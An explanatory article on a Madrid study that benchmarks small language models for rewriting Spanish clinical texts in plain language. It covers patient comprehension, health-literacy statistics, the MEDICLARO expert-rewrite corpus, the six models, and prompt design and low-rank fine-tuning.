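# Evaluating small AI language models that rewrite Spanish medical reports in plain language

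## Why medical reports are hard for patients, and what the Madrid study asked

A medical report records a consultation, an emergency visit or a hospital stay, with the diagnosis and the treatment. Clinicians write it largely for other clinicians, such as the family doctor who takes over after a discharge or the next specialist, but the patient gets the same document and has to act on it at home. Language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can now rewrite a whole report in simpler words. On 10 November 2026 the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid (UC3M) announced, in *Nuevas herramientas de IA para simplificar informes médicos y mejorar la comunicación*, a comparison of six such models on Spanish clinical texts. A rewrite helps only if it is easier to read and still medically correct, so an evaluation has to check both.

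### What the patient is up against

These two lines are an invented report, in the style that a doctor in a Spanish emergency department might use:

> Varón 68 a. HTA, FA en tto con ACO. Disnea y edemas en MMII de 5 d. Dx: IC descompensada.
>
> Furosemida 40 mg 1-0-0. Suspender AINE. Analítica con iones en 7 d por su MAP.

A family doctor can read this report in seconds. The patient is a 68-year-old man with high blood pressure (HTA) and atrial fibrillation (FA), an irregular heartbeat, who takes oral anticoagulants (ACO). For five days he has been short of breath and his legs (MMII) have been swollen. The diagnosis (Dx) is heart failure (IC) that has got worse. He should take one 40 mg tablet of furosemide in the morning and none at midday or at night, stop taking anti-inflammatory painkillers (AINE), and have a blood test through his family doctor (MAP) in a week.

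Expanding the abbreviations removes only part of the difficulty. *Disnea* and *edemas* are terms of Greek origin for breathlessness and swelling. *Descompensada* is an everyday word for "unbalanced" with a narrower medical sense. The only verb in the two lines is an infinitive, *suspender*, so the reader has to work out who should do what. The report also leaves out the reasons for its instructions. Furosemide makes the kidneys drain excess fluid and can upset the salts in the blood, which is why the test is needed. Ibuprofen is one of the AINE. It can make heart failure worse, and together with an anticoagulant it raises the risk of bleeding. A doctor knows all this from memory, but a patient who does not know that the ibuprofen in his kitchen is an AINE can go on taking it while believing he is following the report.

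Real reports have the same features. Estopà, López-Fuentes and Porras-Garzón (2020), in *Terminology in Written Medical Reports*, started from 50 reports in Spanish and Catalan on patients with rare diseases. They describe texts with many nouns and few verbs, full of unexpanded abbreviations and opaque terms. An abbreviation can have several meanings. AA, for example, can stand for acute abdomen, amino acid, abdominal appendicitis, ascending aorta or abdominal aorta. Diseases can also have several names, such as stroke, brain attack and cerebrovascular accident, and patients who see two names for the same disease may think they have two conditions.

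The same researchers scored the reports with INFLESZ, which estimates how easy a Spanish text is to read from the length of its words and sentences. It put 55% of the reports in its two difficult bands, 36% in the normal band and 9% in the easy one. The researchers did not trust the normal and easy ratings, because such formulas were not made for text with so many specialist terms. For example, "Dx: IC descompensada" in the invented report is hard for a patient to understand, even though the sentence is very short and two of its three words have only two letters.

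To test comprehension directly, the Madrid researchers took one real report and wrote an "enriched" version that expanded the abbreviations, explained the terms, gave each sentence a subject and a verb, and kept all the information. A hundred people read both versions, half of them starting with the original. They answered four questions about terms and abbreviations in the text, such as what nephrocalcinosis is. A correct answer earned 3 points, an imprecise one 2, no answer or "don't know" 1, and a wrong answer 0, because the researchers considered acting on a mistaken belief more dangerous than not acting. The average score was 4.5 out of 12 for the original, barely above the 4 points for answering "don't know" every time, and 10.4 for the enriched version. Participants with more education also struggled with the original. The share of participants who named the abbreviations as an obstacle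 was 92% after reading the original and 27% after reading the enriched version.

The study used a single report, and the questions behind the averages tested vocabulary rather than whether a reader would take the right tablet at the right time. Everyone also read the report twice, once in each version. Anyone who began with the enriched version could carry its explanations over to the original, which would make the gap between the two smaller. Estopà and colleagues add that enriching reports by hand takes a great deal of time and labour, which is the practical reason to automate it.

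Institutions often publish general health information in two versions, one for health professionals and one for patients. *PlainPairs* (2026) compares the two versions of cancer summaries. In 135 of 136 Spanish pairs, the patient version was easier to read on the Szigriszt-Pazos readability scale, where higher scores mean easier text. The median scores, which the paper treats as provisional, were 57.7 for the patient versions and 46.9 for the professional ones. In English, the patient versions were also about half as long. A disease summary can serve everyone who has the disease, but a report on one man's heart failure needs its own patient version.

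### Where the 46% comes from

The university opens its case for the study with a figure from Paloma Martínez, one of the authors: "46% of European citizens face difficulties understanding medical documents". The English wording comes from Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026). Neither the Spanish nor the English text gives a source for the figure. The English introduces it with "We observed", which readers could take to mean that the team found it themselves, but the Spanish *hemos visto* is closer to "we have seen".

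The figure probably comes from the European Health Literacy Population Survey 2019–2021 (HLS19). M-POHL, a network under the World Health Organization that measures health literacy, ran the survey. Health literacy covers people's knowledge, motivation and ability to find, understand, judge and use health information. In *Executive Summary of the International Report on the Methodology, Results, and Recommendations*, Pelikan, Straßmayr and colleagues (2022) rated the health literacy of about 33% of respondents as "problematic" and 13% as "inadequate", which adds up to 46%.

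The survey measured more than the ability to read a document. Respondents rated twelve tasks from "very easy" to "very difficult", all listed in *Measuring Comprehensive, General Health Literacy in the General Adult Population* (Pelikan, Link and colleagues, 2022). The tasks range from finding professional help when ill to judging how one's housing affects one's health, but none concerns the respondent's own medical report. The closest are understanding what to do in a medical emergency, understanding information about recommended screenings, and acting on advice from a doctor or pharmacist, which only 8% found difficult. The hardest were weighing up treatment options (42%) and using the mass media to decide how to protect oneself from illness (40%). A person can therefore be in the 46% because they have trouble with media information and treatment choices, yet read a discharge report easily,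 and a person outside the 46% can still find one difficult.

The survey recorded how difficult people believe the tasks to be, without having them read a text and answer questions about it. Each respondent's score is the percentage of tasks they rated easy or very easy, and the researchers set cut-off points to divide the scores into four levels. On average only 24% of the answers were "difficult" or "very difficult", so the 46% depends a good deal on where the cut-offs lie. In nine countries a separate set of questions covered communication with physicians, and there Pelikan and colleagues estimate that 10–20% of people have problems. Those questions are closer to the subject, but they concern conversation in the consulting room rather than written reports.

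"European citizens" also needs qualifying, because M-POHL's *HLS19* lists 42,445 interviews in 17 countries, including Israel and the Russian Federation but not Spain. The share of people with limited health literacy, the two lower levels together, ranged from 25% to 72% across countries. Countries interviewed people by telephone, on the web or face to face, with response rates between 4% and 94%. M-POHL's *Short Summary of the International Report on the Methodology, Results, and Recommendations* (2021) urges caution in comparing countries and concludes that each needs its own measurement.

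At least half of the Spanish respondents in the first European health literacy survey, from 2009 to 2012, had limited health literacy, according to Tamayo Fonseca (2023). A successor to HLS19 is under way, with data collection planned to run until June 2026, but M-POHL's *About the OHL Project* did not include Spain among the 22 countries it listed for the survey in 2024.

Writers often paraphrase such figures loosely. *Health Information*, from the French public health agency Santé publique France, describes a national result of 44% as the share of adults who "have difficulty understanding and applying health information". Martínez's wording goes further by referring to medical documents rather than health information. The share of Europeans who cannot follow their own reports may be lower than 46%, but it may also be higher, since even educated readers did badly with the report in the test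 by Estopà and colleagues. That kind of test is stronger evidence of the need for better reports than the survey is.

### Plain language, and the models that are to write it

The international standard ISO 24495-1:2023 defines plain language as writing that its intended readers can easily find, understand and use. Lourdes Moreno, another author of the study, stresses in the announcement that besides using shorter sentences and simpler words, the writer has to put the content in a coherent order and guide readers to the information they need. In the invented report, that might mean starting with what the man should do today and leaving his medical history for later.

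Easy-to-read is a stricter format than plain language. It is for people with intellectual disabilities or reading difficulties, and writers check the text with such readers before releasing it. Moreno and Martínez (2026) compare the two formats in *A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation*. Plain language is for a broad public and uses everyday words, the active voice and short paragraphs. Easy-to-read calls for one idea per sentence, very common words, bulleted lists and many visual examples. Spain has its own standard for it, UNE 153101 EX:2018. The Madrid study is about plain language, so a good result would not mean that a text is suitable for readers who need easy-to-read.

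A language model produces text piece by piece, using patterns it has learned from a very large body of writing. Its parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and "3B" after a model's name means that it has three billion of them. A small language model has up to a few billion parameters and can run on one graphics card; the six in the study have between one and seven billion. The user instructs the model with a prompt, which is written text supplied along with the text to be rewritten. In fine-tuning, developers change an existing model's parameters by training it further on examples of one task, here clinical texts paired with expert rewrites.

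The researchers belong to HULAT, the Human Language and Accessibility Technologies group at UC3M. On its news page, HULAT (2026) says it is interested in small, openly available models partly because of energy use. It also argues against evaluating them with automatic scores alone, since these do not always show whether a text is understandable or has kept its meaning.

### The study

Martínez, Jesús M. Sánchez-Gómez and Moreno published "Benchmark of small language models for plain-language simplification in Spanish clinical texts" in the journal *Scientific Reports*. A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing models. Spain's State Research Agency funded the work through HumanAI, a project that UC3M runs with the Universidad Complutense de Madrid from September 2024 to August 2027. HumanAI's main goal is to develop AI tools in Spanish for people with intellectual disabilities, but the study's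 plain-language texts are for a wider readership of patients in general.

The paper predates the November announcement. The record of the study's texts, *MEDICLARO CORPUS* (2026), is dated 27 January 2026. HULAT lists the article without a day, between an item on a late May meeting and one on a conference of 1–4 September. If the list is in date order, the paper came out in the summer or at the start of September. The researchers call the timing opportune because a Spanish decree on cognitive accessibility takes effect on 2 January 2027.

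The Madrid researchers asked how well small models can turn Spanish clinical texts into plain language, and which model does it best. They measured five things. Simplification is how much simpler the model made the text, and readability is how easy the result is to read. Semantic similarity is a computed estimate of how close two texts are in meaning. Factual consistency is whether the original report supports everything in the rewrite. Environmental impact covers the burden of running the models. UC3M names these measures in its announcement but does not give the formulas or the scores.

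Two of the five can conflict. A good plain-language version of the invented report would name ibuprofen among the drugs to avoid, because that is the word on the patient's box of tablets. The original never mentions ibuprofen, so a strict check of factual consistency would mark the addition as unsupported, even though it is true and may be the most useful sentence on the page. The announcement does not give the researchers' rule for such cases.

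They found no single best model among the six. The models come from four families, and all four made errors of a kind that Martínez thinks makes human supervision necessary.

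## Writing the reference texts: 50 clinical cases and 150 expert rewrites

Researchers usually judge a model's rewrite of a medical text by comparing it with a reference version, a human expert's rewrite of the same text. For the Madrid study, three experts each rewrote 50 Spanish clinical cases in plain language. The researchers call the collection of 50 originals and 150 rewrites MEDICLARO. According to UC3M, the three versions of each case are independent of one another.

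*MEDICLARO CORPUS* describes the three as senior specialists with more than 25 years' experience in plain language and cognitive accessibility, which means making information easier to understand. They have worked in health, public administration and banking, particularly with people with intellectual disabilities. For the rewrites, they followed ISO 24495-1 and field-specific guidelines that the record does not name.

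The originals come from the Andalusian Society of Family and Community Medicine (SAMFyC). They are clinical cases, which doctors write up so that colleagues can learn from one patient, although the announcement calls them medical reports. García Subies, Barbero Jiménez and Martínez (2025) collected 519 such cases from the 2017 to 2023 issues of SAMFyC's clinical case journal, as part of a much larger set of Spanish clinical texts described in *ClinText-SP and RigoBERTa Clinical*. Martínez worked on both projects, so the 50 cases probably come from those 519.

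### What the standard asks of a medical text

ISO 24495-1, *Plain language* (2023), has four principles: readers get what they need, can easily find it, can easily understand it and can easily use it. To meet the first, writers should establish before drafting who will read the document, why and in what circumstances, and choose the content accordingly. A patient's version can omit a laboratory value that matters only to the next doctor, but it should keep the reason for a follow-up test. The standard also counts as a reader anyone who has the document read to them, such as a man with poor eyesight whose daughter reads him his report.

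One of its rules is that when a document's audiences have conflicting needs, the primary audience's needs come first. The primary audience of a medical report is other clinicians, and a doctor who shortens the report or makes it less precise for the patient may make it less useful to them. This helps explain why patients need a separate version.

Readers' ability to find information depends on structure. Headings should let them predict what comes next, and supplementary information should be kept separate. A heading such as "When to go to the emergency department" helps a patient find the right lines quickly. The third principle covers what most people think of as plain language, such as familiar words, clear and concise sentences, and coherent paragraphs. It also includes a respectful tone. Spanish doctors often write *niega consumo de alcohol*, "denies drinking alcohol", which is routine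 among colleagues but can sound like an accusation to the patient.

The fourth principle is that writers should evaluate a document while they draft it, then with readers, and again once it is in use. ISO considers a text that follows the first three principles likely to work, but holds that only evaluation can ensure it. Neither the corpus record nor the announcement mentions patients or other lay readers checking the 150 rewrites. Unless such a check took place, comparing a model's output with the reference versions shows only how close it comes to what three experts expect patients to understand.

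### One case and two good rewrites

This invented case imitates the style of a family medicine journal, though a real one would be much longer:

> Mujer de 46 años con hipotiroidismo en tratamiento con levotiroxina, que consulta por astenia y disnea de esfuerzo de dos meses de evolución. Hb 9,8 g/dl, ferritina 6 ng/ml. JC: anemia ferropénica secundaria a SMA. Se pauta sulfato ferroso v.o., 1 comp./24 h, separado 4 h de la LT4. Control analítico en 4 semanas y derivación a Ginecología.

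A woman who takes levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid has become tired and breathless. Blood tests show anaemia from a lack of iron. The doctor thinks heavy periods caused it and treats it with iron tablets.

A rewriter might start by changing the order. The case follows the doctor's work, from history and complaint through tests to diagnosis and treatment, but the patient needs the diagnosis and treatment first. The rewriter can cut most of the history, because the patient knows her age and how long she has been tired, but must keep the levothyroxine, because iron interferes with it.

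The terms *astenia* and *disnea de esfuerzo* then become "tiredness" and "getting out of breath". *Anemia ferropénica*, iron-deficiency anaemia, is worth keeping with an explanation, because the patient will probably come across the term again at the gynaecologist's.

The abbreviations need more care. SMA stands for *sangrado menstrual abundante*, or heavy periods. LT4 is levothyroxine, so the case uses two names for one drug. A patient who misses this cannot follow the instruction to take it four hours apart from the iron, so the rewrite should use one name throughout. It can leave out *v.o.* ("by mouth") because people know how to take a tablet.

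The sentence beginning *Se pauta* packs a drug, a dose and a precaution behind an impersonal verb. It splits into two instructions, one with "take" and one with "leave". The blood test and the referral at the end become things for her to do. Here the rewriter runs into a gap, because the case does not say who books the gynaecology appointment. Colleagues reading a journal have no use for that detail. The patient does, and the rewriter can only ask the doctor or leave the point open. In English, the result might be:

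> You have iron-deficiency anaemia. This means your body does not have enough iron to make the red blood cells it needs. That is why you feel tired and get out of breath. Your heavy periods are causing the lack of iron.
>
> What to do now:
>
> - Take one iron tablet (ferrous sulfate) every day.
> - Leave four hours between the iron tablet and your levothyroxine, the tablet for your thyroid.
> - Have a blood test in four weeks.
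> - See a gynaecologist about your periods. Your doctor has referred you.

Another expert could just as reasonably write:

> Why am I so tired?
>
> Your blood is low in haemoglobin, the substance that carries oxygen around your body. Your level is 9.8, and most women have at least 12. Doctors call this anaemia. Your body needs iron to make haemoglobin, and you have been losing iron through heavy periods.
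>
> How will I get better?
>
> Take one iron tablet a day to rebuild your iron supply. Wait four hours between the iron and your levothyroxine, because iron keeps your body from absorbing levothyroxine properly. A blood test in four weeks will show whether the tablets are working. A gynaecologist will look into your heavy periods.

The two versions have almost no sentences in common. The first is quicker to act on, while the second gives reasons, which may make the woman more careful about the four hours. The second also adds two facts missing from the original, the usual haemoglobin level and the reason for the gap, whereas the first drops both laboratory values.

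If the first were the only reference version, a model that wrote something like the second would score unfairly low. With several versions, a scoring method can credit resemblance to any of them. The versions also show how much good rewrites differ. If two experts' rewrites of the same case are only moderately alike, a model's rewrite can be good even if it is only moderately similar to either of them. The announcement does not give a figure for how much the three experts' versions differ.

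### Journal cases and patients' own reports

Doctors writing up a case for a journal have time to explain their reasoning to strangers in full sentences, but in an emergency department they write for people who know the abbreviations. The texts can also differ greatly in length. In the collection by García Subies and colleagues, the SAMFyC cases average 1,364 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), the 3,219 radiology reports average 343, and the 9,000 referrals from waiting lists in Chilean public hospitals average only 52. Referrals are especially short, and a Spanish discharge report may be much longer. Still, a model that can simplify a journal's complete sentences may not be able to interpret "Dx: IC descompensada".

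The announcement does not describe how the Madrid researchers chose their 50 cases. For SympTEMIST, another Spanish collection, a clinician picked the 1,000 published cases by hand for their similarity to real clinical texts in structure and content, according to its *Corpus Description*.

Published cases were still a good choice because patients' reports are confidential, while journal cases are already anonymous and other researchers can read them. One drawback is that the six models may have been trained on the originals, which had probably been public for years. The models are much less likely to have been trained on the experts' rewrites.

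### Plain-language experts and medical judgement

The corpus record describes the three rewriters as accessibility specialists and does not identify any of them as a clinician. Neither the record nor the announcement mentions a clinician checking their versions. Most of the steps in the invented case require writing skill, but some require medical knowledge. A rewriter who does not recognise LT4 as levothyroxine could drop the four-hour gap as a technicality. If a reference version contained an error like that, a model could learn it during fine-tuning and then score well for repeating it.

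General guidance on plain language would not help much with the medical side. Martínez Sánchez (2026), in *Los límites del lenguaje claro en español*, examined ten public guides to clear writing, about 114,000 words in all, from Spanish regional governments, Madrid's city council, the Royal Spanish Academy, the European Union and others. The guides use *persona* ("person") 806 times, *ciudadanía* ("citizens") 162 times and *paciente* ("patient") 9 times. Only the Academy's guide treats health communication as a separate subject, with a section on the gap between doctors and patients.

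The word counts show little by themselves because the guides are for public administration in general, as Martínez Sánchez acknowledges. The advice is more informative. All ten guides cover how to organise a text, specialised vocabulary and ways of checking that a text is clear. Six deal with empathy towards the reader and five with risk and uncertainty, mostly in general terms. The guides also give no clear guidance on which medical terms to keep or replace.

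A report may end *no se descarta neoplasia*, meaning that the doctors cannot yet rule out a tumour that may be cancer. One rewriter might put "You might have cancer", and another "The tests so far cannot tell us whether this is cancer". These two versions may leave the patient with very different ideas of the danger. Both are short and use everyday words, so advice on sentence length does not help a rewriter choose between them.

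Martínez Sánchez studied what guides recommend, so the findings do not show that Spanish hospitals communicate badly. The ten guides do not include hospitals' own style guides or the Spanish edition of ISO 24495-1, although the article describes that standard as equally general, with no guidelines specific to health. The Madrid rewriters may have found better advice on risk in their field-specific guidelines, but the announcement does not give their rules for sentences about risk.

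### Fifty documents, and how to divide them

According to the announcement, the researchers used the original cases and their rewrites both to tune the models and to evaluate them. This is normal practice as long as each case is used for only one of the two purposes, because a model tested on a case from its fine-tuning data may reproduce the rewrite it was trained on. Since each case has three rewrites, the researchers would have to divide the corpus by case rather than by rewrite. Otherwise, two rewrites of a case could go into the tuning set and the third into the test set, and the model would be tested on a case after training on the original and two good rewrites of it. The announcement does not say how they divided the corpus.

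Whatever the method, the test set is small. If 40 cases went to tuning and 10 to testing, a common proportion, one bad rewrite would make up a tenth of the test results. The main worry is that such a small test could miss rare errors. If a model made no dangerous mistakes in 10 randomly chosen cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 50 cases without a dangerous mistake, the limit would be about 6%, which is still high for medical instructions. The 150 rewrites do not lower these limits, because they are based on the same 50 cases. Researchers can, however, test every case once by rotating the groups and tuning a fresh copy of the model each time.

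CLARA-MeD, a project based at Spain's National Research Council, instead gathered texts that already existed in a professional and a simplified version. *Building a comparable corpus and a benchmark for Spanish medical text simplification* reports 24,298 such pairs: 10,211 of drug leaflets and product summaries, 8,138 of systematic review abstracts, 5,748 of clinical trial announcements and 201 of cancer summaries. Since the two texts in a pair do not correspond line by line, annotators matched 3,800 professional sentences with their simplified counterparts. The annotators' agreement was high, at 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

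Three linguists also simplified 1,200 sentences from trial announcements for the project. According to *CLARA-MeD simplified sentences*, they chose sentences that were ambiguous or longer than 25 words. They wrote two versions of each, one with simpler grammar only and one with simpler words as well, and published their guidelines with the data. *Computational Linguistics Approaches to Readability and Automatic Simplification of Medical Discourse* lists a psychiatrist and two lexicographers from Spain's National Academy of Medicine among the CLARA-MeD team.

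Campillos-Llanos, Terroba and colleagues (2024), in *Replace, Paraphrase or Fine-tune?*, used both sets of sentences to compare ways of simplifying medical text. They used 80% of the sentences for training and 20% for testing, over five rounds, a split that the Madrid announcement does not give. Eleven linguists and documentalists judged a sample of the output. They rated simple replacement from a medical word list highest for preserving meaning, although the sentences read less smoothly. The researchers had excluded two models from this human evaluation, despite their high automatic scores, after finding serious errors in their output. One had explained *profilaxis*, which means prevention, as a serious allergic reaction.

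MEDICLARO is far smaller than CLARA-MeD but better suited to the task because it contains whole documents, each with three rewrites. Unlike CLARA-MeD's sentence pairs, these can show a model what to put first, what to leave out and where to place a heading. Those decisions fall under the first two principles of the ISO standard and make up much of the work in the invented case. Neither collection consists of reports that patients received.

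### Who can read the texts

The January 2026 record of MEDICLARO on Zenodo, a public repository for research data, listed the files as restricted. Anyone could read the description, but people had to request access to the texts. In the November announcement, Martínez says the dataset, the adapted models and the prompts are accessible on GitHub and Zenodo. HumanAI's *MEDICLARO and a New Benchmark for Spanish Clinical Plain Language* also describes open resources for researchers. Both accounts can be right if the team opened the files in the meantime, for example when the paper came out.

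The CLARA-MeD corpus is available to download, and the licence given in *CLARA-MeD-corpus.zip* allows others to share and adapt it non-commercially. Similar access to MEDICLARO would let clinicians check the 150 rewrites for medical mistakes and let other researchers test newer models on the same cases.

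## Choosing a small model and adapting it

Once researchers have the expert rewrites, they need models to rewrite reports. A hospital would want a model that runs on affordable hardware, writes good Spanish and correctly interprets medical terms such as *ferropénica*. The six models in the Madrid study come from four groups of developers with different priorities. Researchers can use a model with a prompt alone or fine-tune it on the expert rewrites.

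### The six models

| Model | Maker | Released | Languages | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Meta | September 2024 | Eight officially supported, including Spanish | Decoder-only |
| Salamandra 2B and 7B | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | 2024 | 35 European languages | Decoder-only |
| RigoChat-v2 7B | Instituto de Ingeniería del Conocimiento, Madrid | By March 2025 | Extra training in Spanish on top of a multilingual model | Decoder-only |
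| Medical-mT5 3B | University of the Basque Country and partners | By April 2024 | Medical text in English, Spanish, French and Italian on top of a model for 101 languages | Encoder-decoder |

Meta designed the two Llama models for general use, not for medicine or for Spanish in particular. It made them by removing parts of a larger Llama model and training what was left to imitate the output of larger ones.

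The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained Salamandra from scratch, giving priority to the languages of Spain. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), Spanish makes up about 17% of the words in the training data and English 42%. The developers used the Spanish text twice to reach that share, and they added Spanish biomedical, scientific and legal texts. Salamandra processes numbers one digit at a time, which the developers hoped would help it handle figures. That could matter for medical reports, because the rewrite has to copy every dose exactly. The chat versions can follow instructions, but when the report came out the developers had not yet trained them on people's preferences between answers.

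RigoChat-v2 did get that kind of training. *RigoChat 2* (Santamaría Gómez, García Subies and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Instituto de Ingeniería del Conocimiento (IIC) took Qwen2.5 7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on nearly 22,000 Spanish conversations. The training data pair a better answer with a worse one, and the training makes the model more likely to produce the better one. The developers assumed that an expert's answer was always better than a model's. To rank the models' answers, they used another model as a judge, although it had given the same score as human evaluators in only 43 of 90 trial conversations. The whole training took 8.5 hours on one graphics card, according to IIC. Two of RigoChat's developers, García Subies and Barbero Jiménez, also worked with Martínez on the collection that contains the SAMFyC cases.

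Medical-mT5 is the only one of the six models that its developers adapted to medicine. García-Ferrero, Agerri and colleagues (*Medical mT5*, 2024) continued training Google's multilingual mT5 on three billion words of medical text. About a billion of these were Spanish, but only some 350,000 came from a dedicated collection of clinical cases. Because memory was limited, the developers trained the 3B version on passages of at most 480 tokens. The average SAMFyC case is nearly three times as long, allowing for small differences in how models count tokens. The model can accept longer texts, but the announcement does not describe how the Madrid researchers handled them.

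Medical-mT5 is also an encoder-decoder model, while the other five are decoder-only. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder processes the whole report and represents each word using the words on both sides of it. The decoder then generates the new text one token at a time, using the encoder's output. A decoder-only model has a single network that processes the prompt, the report and the rewrite as one continuous text, and also generates the rewrite one token at a time. It represents each word using only the text before it.

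In "IC descompensada", for example, IC could stand for *insuficiencia cardíaca* (heart failure) or *interconsulta* (a referral to another doctor). An encoder can use *descompensada* when it processes IC. A decoder-only model processes IC before *descompensada*, but it has processed the entire report by the time it starts the rewrite, so it can still interpret IC correctly.

A model's training probably matters more for simplification than its architecture. García-Ferrero and colleagues trained Medical-mT5 to fill gaps in medical texts, not to follow instructions, so it needs fine-tuning before it can simplify a report. The chat version of a decoder-only model can try the task from a prompt alone. UC3M does not say whether the researchers used the chat versions of Llama and Salamandra.

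All six models are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, which are far larger and run in data centres. The Madrid results therefore apply to these small models, not to AI in general.

### Running a model inside the hospital

The main argument for a small model is that reports can stay on the hospital's own machines. To use a leading commercial model, a hospital usually has to send each report to an outside company's computers. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026), from Lausanne University Hospital, points out that data protection law and hospitals' own policies restrict this. Most hospitals also lack the hardware to run a large model themselves.

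Whether a model fits on a graphics card depends mainly on memory. The card has to hold all the parameters while the model works, and each parameter normally takes 2 bytes:

- 7 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 14 GB
- 3 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 6 GB

The sizes in the models' names are rounded. Salamandra 7B has 7.77 billion parameters and takes about 15.5 GB, while the 2B version has 2.25 billion and takes 4.5 GB. The text being processed also takes up some of the card's memory. A 24 GB card can run any of the six models. Developers can shrink a model further by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte each, 7 billion parameters take 3.5 GB, though this usually lowers quality somewhat. IIC made compressed versions of RigoChat.

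The Lausanne hospital had three older graphics cards with 24 GB each, 72 GB in all. The cards could not use the 2-byte format of some models, so those models' parameters took 4 bytes each. A model with 24 billion parameters then needs 96 GB, so the researchers had to let the software move the rest to the computer's main memory, which is much slower.

Small models also cost less to run and use less energy per report. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a 3B model needs less than half the computation of a 7B one. A hospital loses some of that saving if staff spend longer correcting the smaller model's rewrites. A hospital with its own copy of a model can also keep using the version it tested, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that it offers online.

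The main argument against small models is quality. A model with fewer parameters can store less knowledge, such as the fact that iron interferes with levothyroxine, and tends to follow complicated instructions less reliably. The Lausanne researchers cite earlier studies in which OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made discharge notes considerably easier to read. But they also cite a finding that about 40% of cases had invented content or important omissions, so the larger models' output still needed checking. A hospital that runs its own model also has to buy and secure the hardware and employ people to maintain it.

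### Three prompts and two models

The easiest way to adapt a model is to change its prompt, because this leaves the parameters unchanged. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, such as to keep every dose and explain each diagnosis in a sentence. The researcher can also add a few examples of good rewrites, but these take up space that a long report may need.

UC3M does not quote the prompts from the 2026 study in its announcement, but members of the same team described an earlier set in detail. Moreno, Sanchez-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *HULAT-UC3M @ CLEARS2025 Subtask 1*, report on their entry in a competition to rewrite Spanish municipal news in plain language. The organisers supplied 2,400 texts from towns such as Alicante and Benidorm, each with a simplified version. The team tried three prompt designs:

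- **Two steps:** one prompt tells the model to delete inessential material, and another tells it to rewrite the rest in short, direct sentences.
- **One prompt:** the model shortens and rewrites in a single pass, with rules such as replacing a list of minor participants with "other authorities".
- **By type of text:** the system first sorts each text into one of four categories, such as event listings or short news items, and then adds rules for that category.

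The team tested the designs on 150 of the 2,400 texts, using Salamandra 7B and RigoChat-v2. It later fine-tuned RigoChat for the two better designs. Each cell below gives readability, where 100 is very easy, and then semantic similarity to the simplified version, where 1 is the maximum.

| Prompt | Salamandra, untuned | RigoChat, untuned | RigoChat, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 74.57 / 0.69 | 76.80 / 0.81 | – |
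| One prompt | 71.98 / 0.49 | 81.90 / 0.85 | 83.22 / 0.81 |
| By type of text | 83.22 / 0.50 | 84.75 / 0.80 | 83.33 / 0.78 |

RigoChat scored higher than Salamandra on both measures with every prompt, but the best prompt depended on the model. Moving from two steps to one raised RigoChat's similarity from 0.81 to 0.85 but lowered Salamandra's from 0.69 to 0.49. Comparing models on a single prompt can therefore favour whichever model that prompt suits. The announcement does not say whether the six models in the 2026 study shared a prompt.

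The single prompt also included an instruction to keep the original's key vocabulary "to ensure high word matching". That made sense in a competition that rewarded similarity, but in a medical report it could lead a model to keep *disnea* where the patient needs "shortness of breath".

The team's software also applied fixed rules before and after each model's rewrite, for example to turn "20:00 hours" into "at 8 in the evening". Similar rules could suit medical reports. A program can write out a dosing code such as "1-0-0" the same way every time, which is safer than having a model interpret it in each report.

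### Fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters takes much more memory than running it, because the training software stores several extra numbers for each parameter. García-Ferrero and colleagues say that a 7B Llama model requires four graphics cards with 80 GB each. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory needed by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original parameters unchanged.

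Most of a language model's parameters sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. At each step, the model multiplies the numbers that represent a token by a matrix W. LoRA replaces W with

W + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices that the training adjusts. The developer chooses the rank r, which sets how narrow they are, and α, which sets how strongly the correction counts. Suppose W has 3072 rows and 3072 columns, as some matrices in Llama 3.2 3B do. B then has 3072 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 3072 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added.

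With r = 8, the numbers to train are:

- for the full matrix: 3072 × 3072 = 9,437,184
- for LoRA: (3072 × 8) + (8 × 3072) = 49,152, or about 0.5% as many

Full fine-tuning can change each of the 9.4 million numbers in the matrix separately, whereas LoRA can only combine eight patterns of change across the whole matrix. Eight patterns are often enough to teach a model a style, such as short sentences addressed to the patient, but LoRA is probably less suited to teaching a large body of medical facts.

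Training usually starts with B full of zeros, so the correction is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as before. The software then gradually adjusts A and B to make the expert rewrites more probable. After training, the developer can permanently add the correction to W without making the model larger. Alternatively, a hospital could store corrections as separate small files, perhaps one for discharge reports and another for consent forms, and use each with the same underlying model.

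Moreno and colleagues used r = 8 and α = 32 for RigoChat, so they multiplied the correction by four. Each training run took about 2.5 hours on a single 23 GB card. García-Ferrero and colleagues had estimated that a 7B Llama model needs an 80 GB card even with LoRA, so the method can work on a much smaller card than they estimated.

Fine-tuning did little to improve the output. With the single prompt, RigoChat's readability rose from 81.90 to 83.22, but its similarity fell from 0.85 to 0.81. With the prompt that sorted texts by type, both scores fell. The team therefore submitted the untuned model with the single prompt. The differences are small, and the paper does not give margins of error. But the tuned model had probably trained on many of the 150 test texts, because they came from the same 2,400 texts the team used for tuning. That should have helped it, so the drop in similarity is more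 surprising.

Moreno and colleagues put much of the blame on the training examples, which came without guidelines and were inconsistent. One original was a short invitation to a programme of equality activities, with the details in attached documents. Its simplified version listed dates and libraries that the invitation did not mention. A model trained on such pairs can learn to invent details, such as a date or a dose in a medical report. Other simplified versions left out relevant content, so a model can also learn to omit it. The simplified versions averaged 189 words, compared with 431 for the originals.

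In the competition, on 607 new texts, the team's system came first for similarity, with 0.75, and last of four for readability, with 69.72. Both scores were well below those on the 150 texts the team used to choose its prompt. Some of the new texts were only fragments, which may explain part of the drop. Another likely reason is that a prompt chosen for its results on one set of texts tends to score lower on others.

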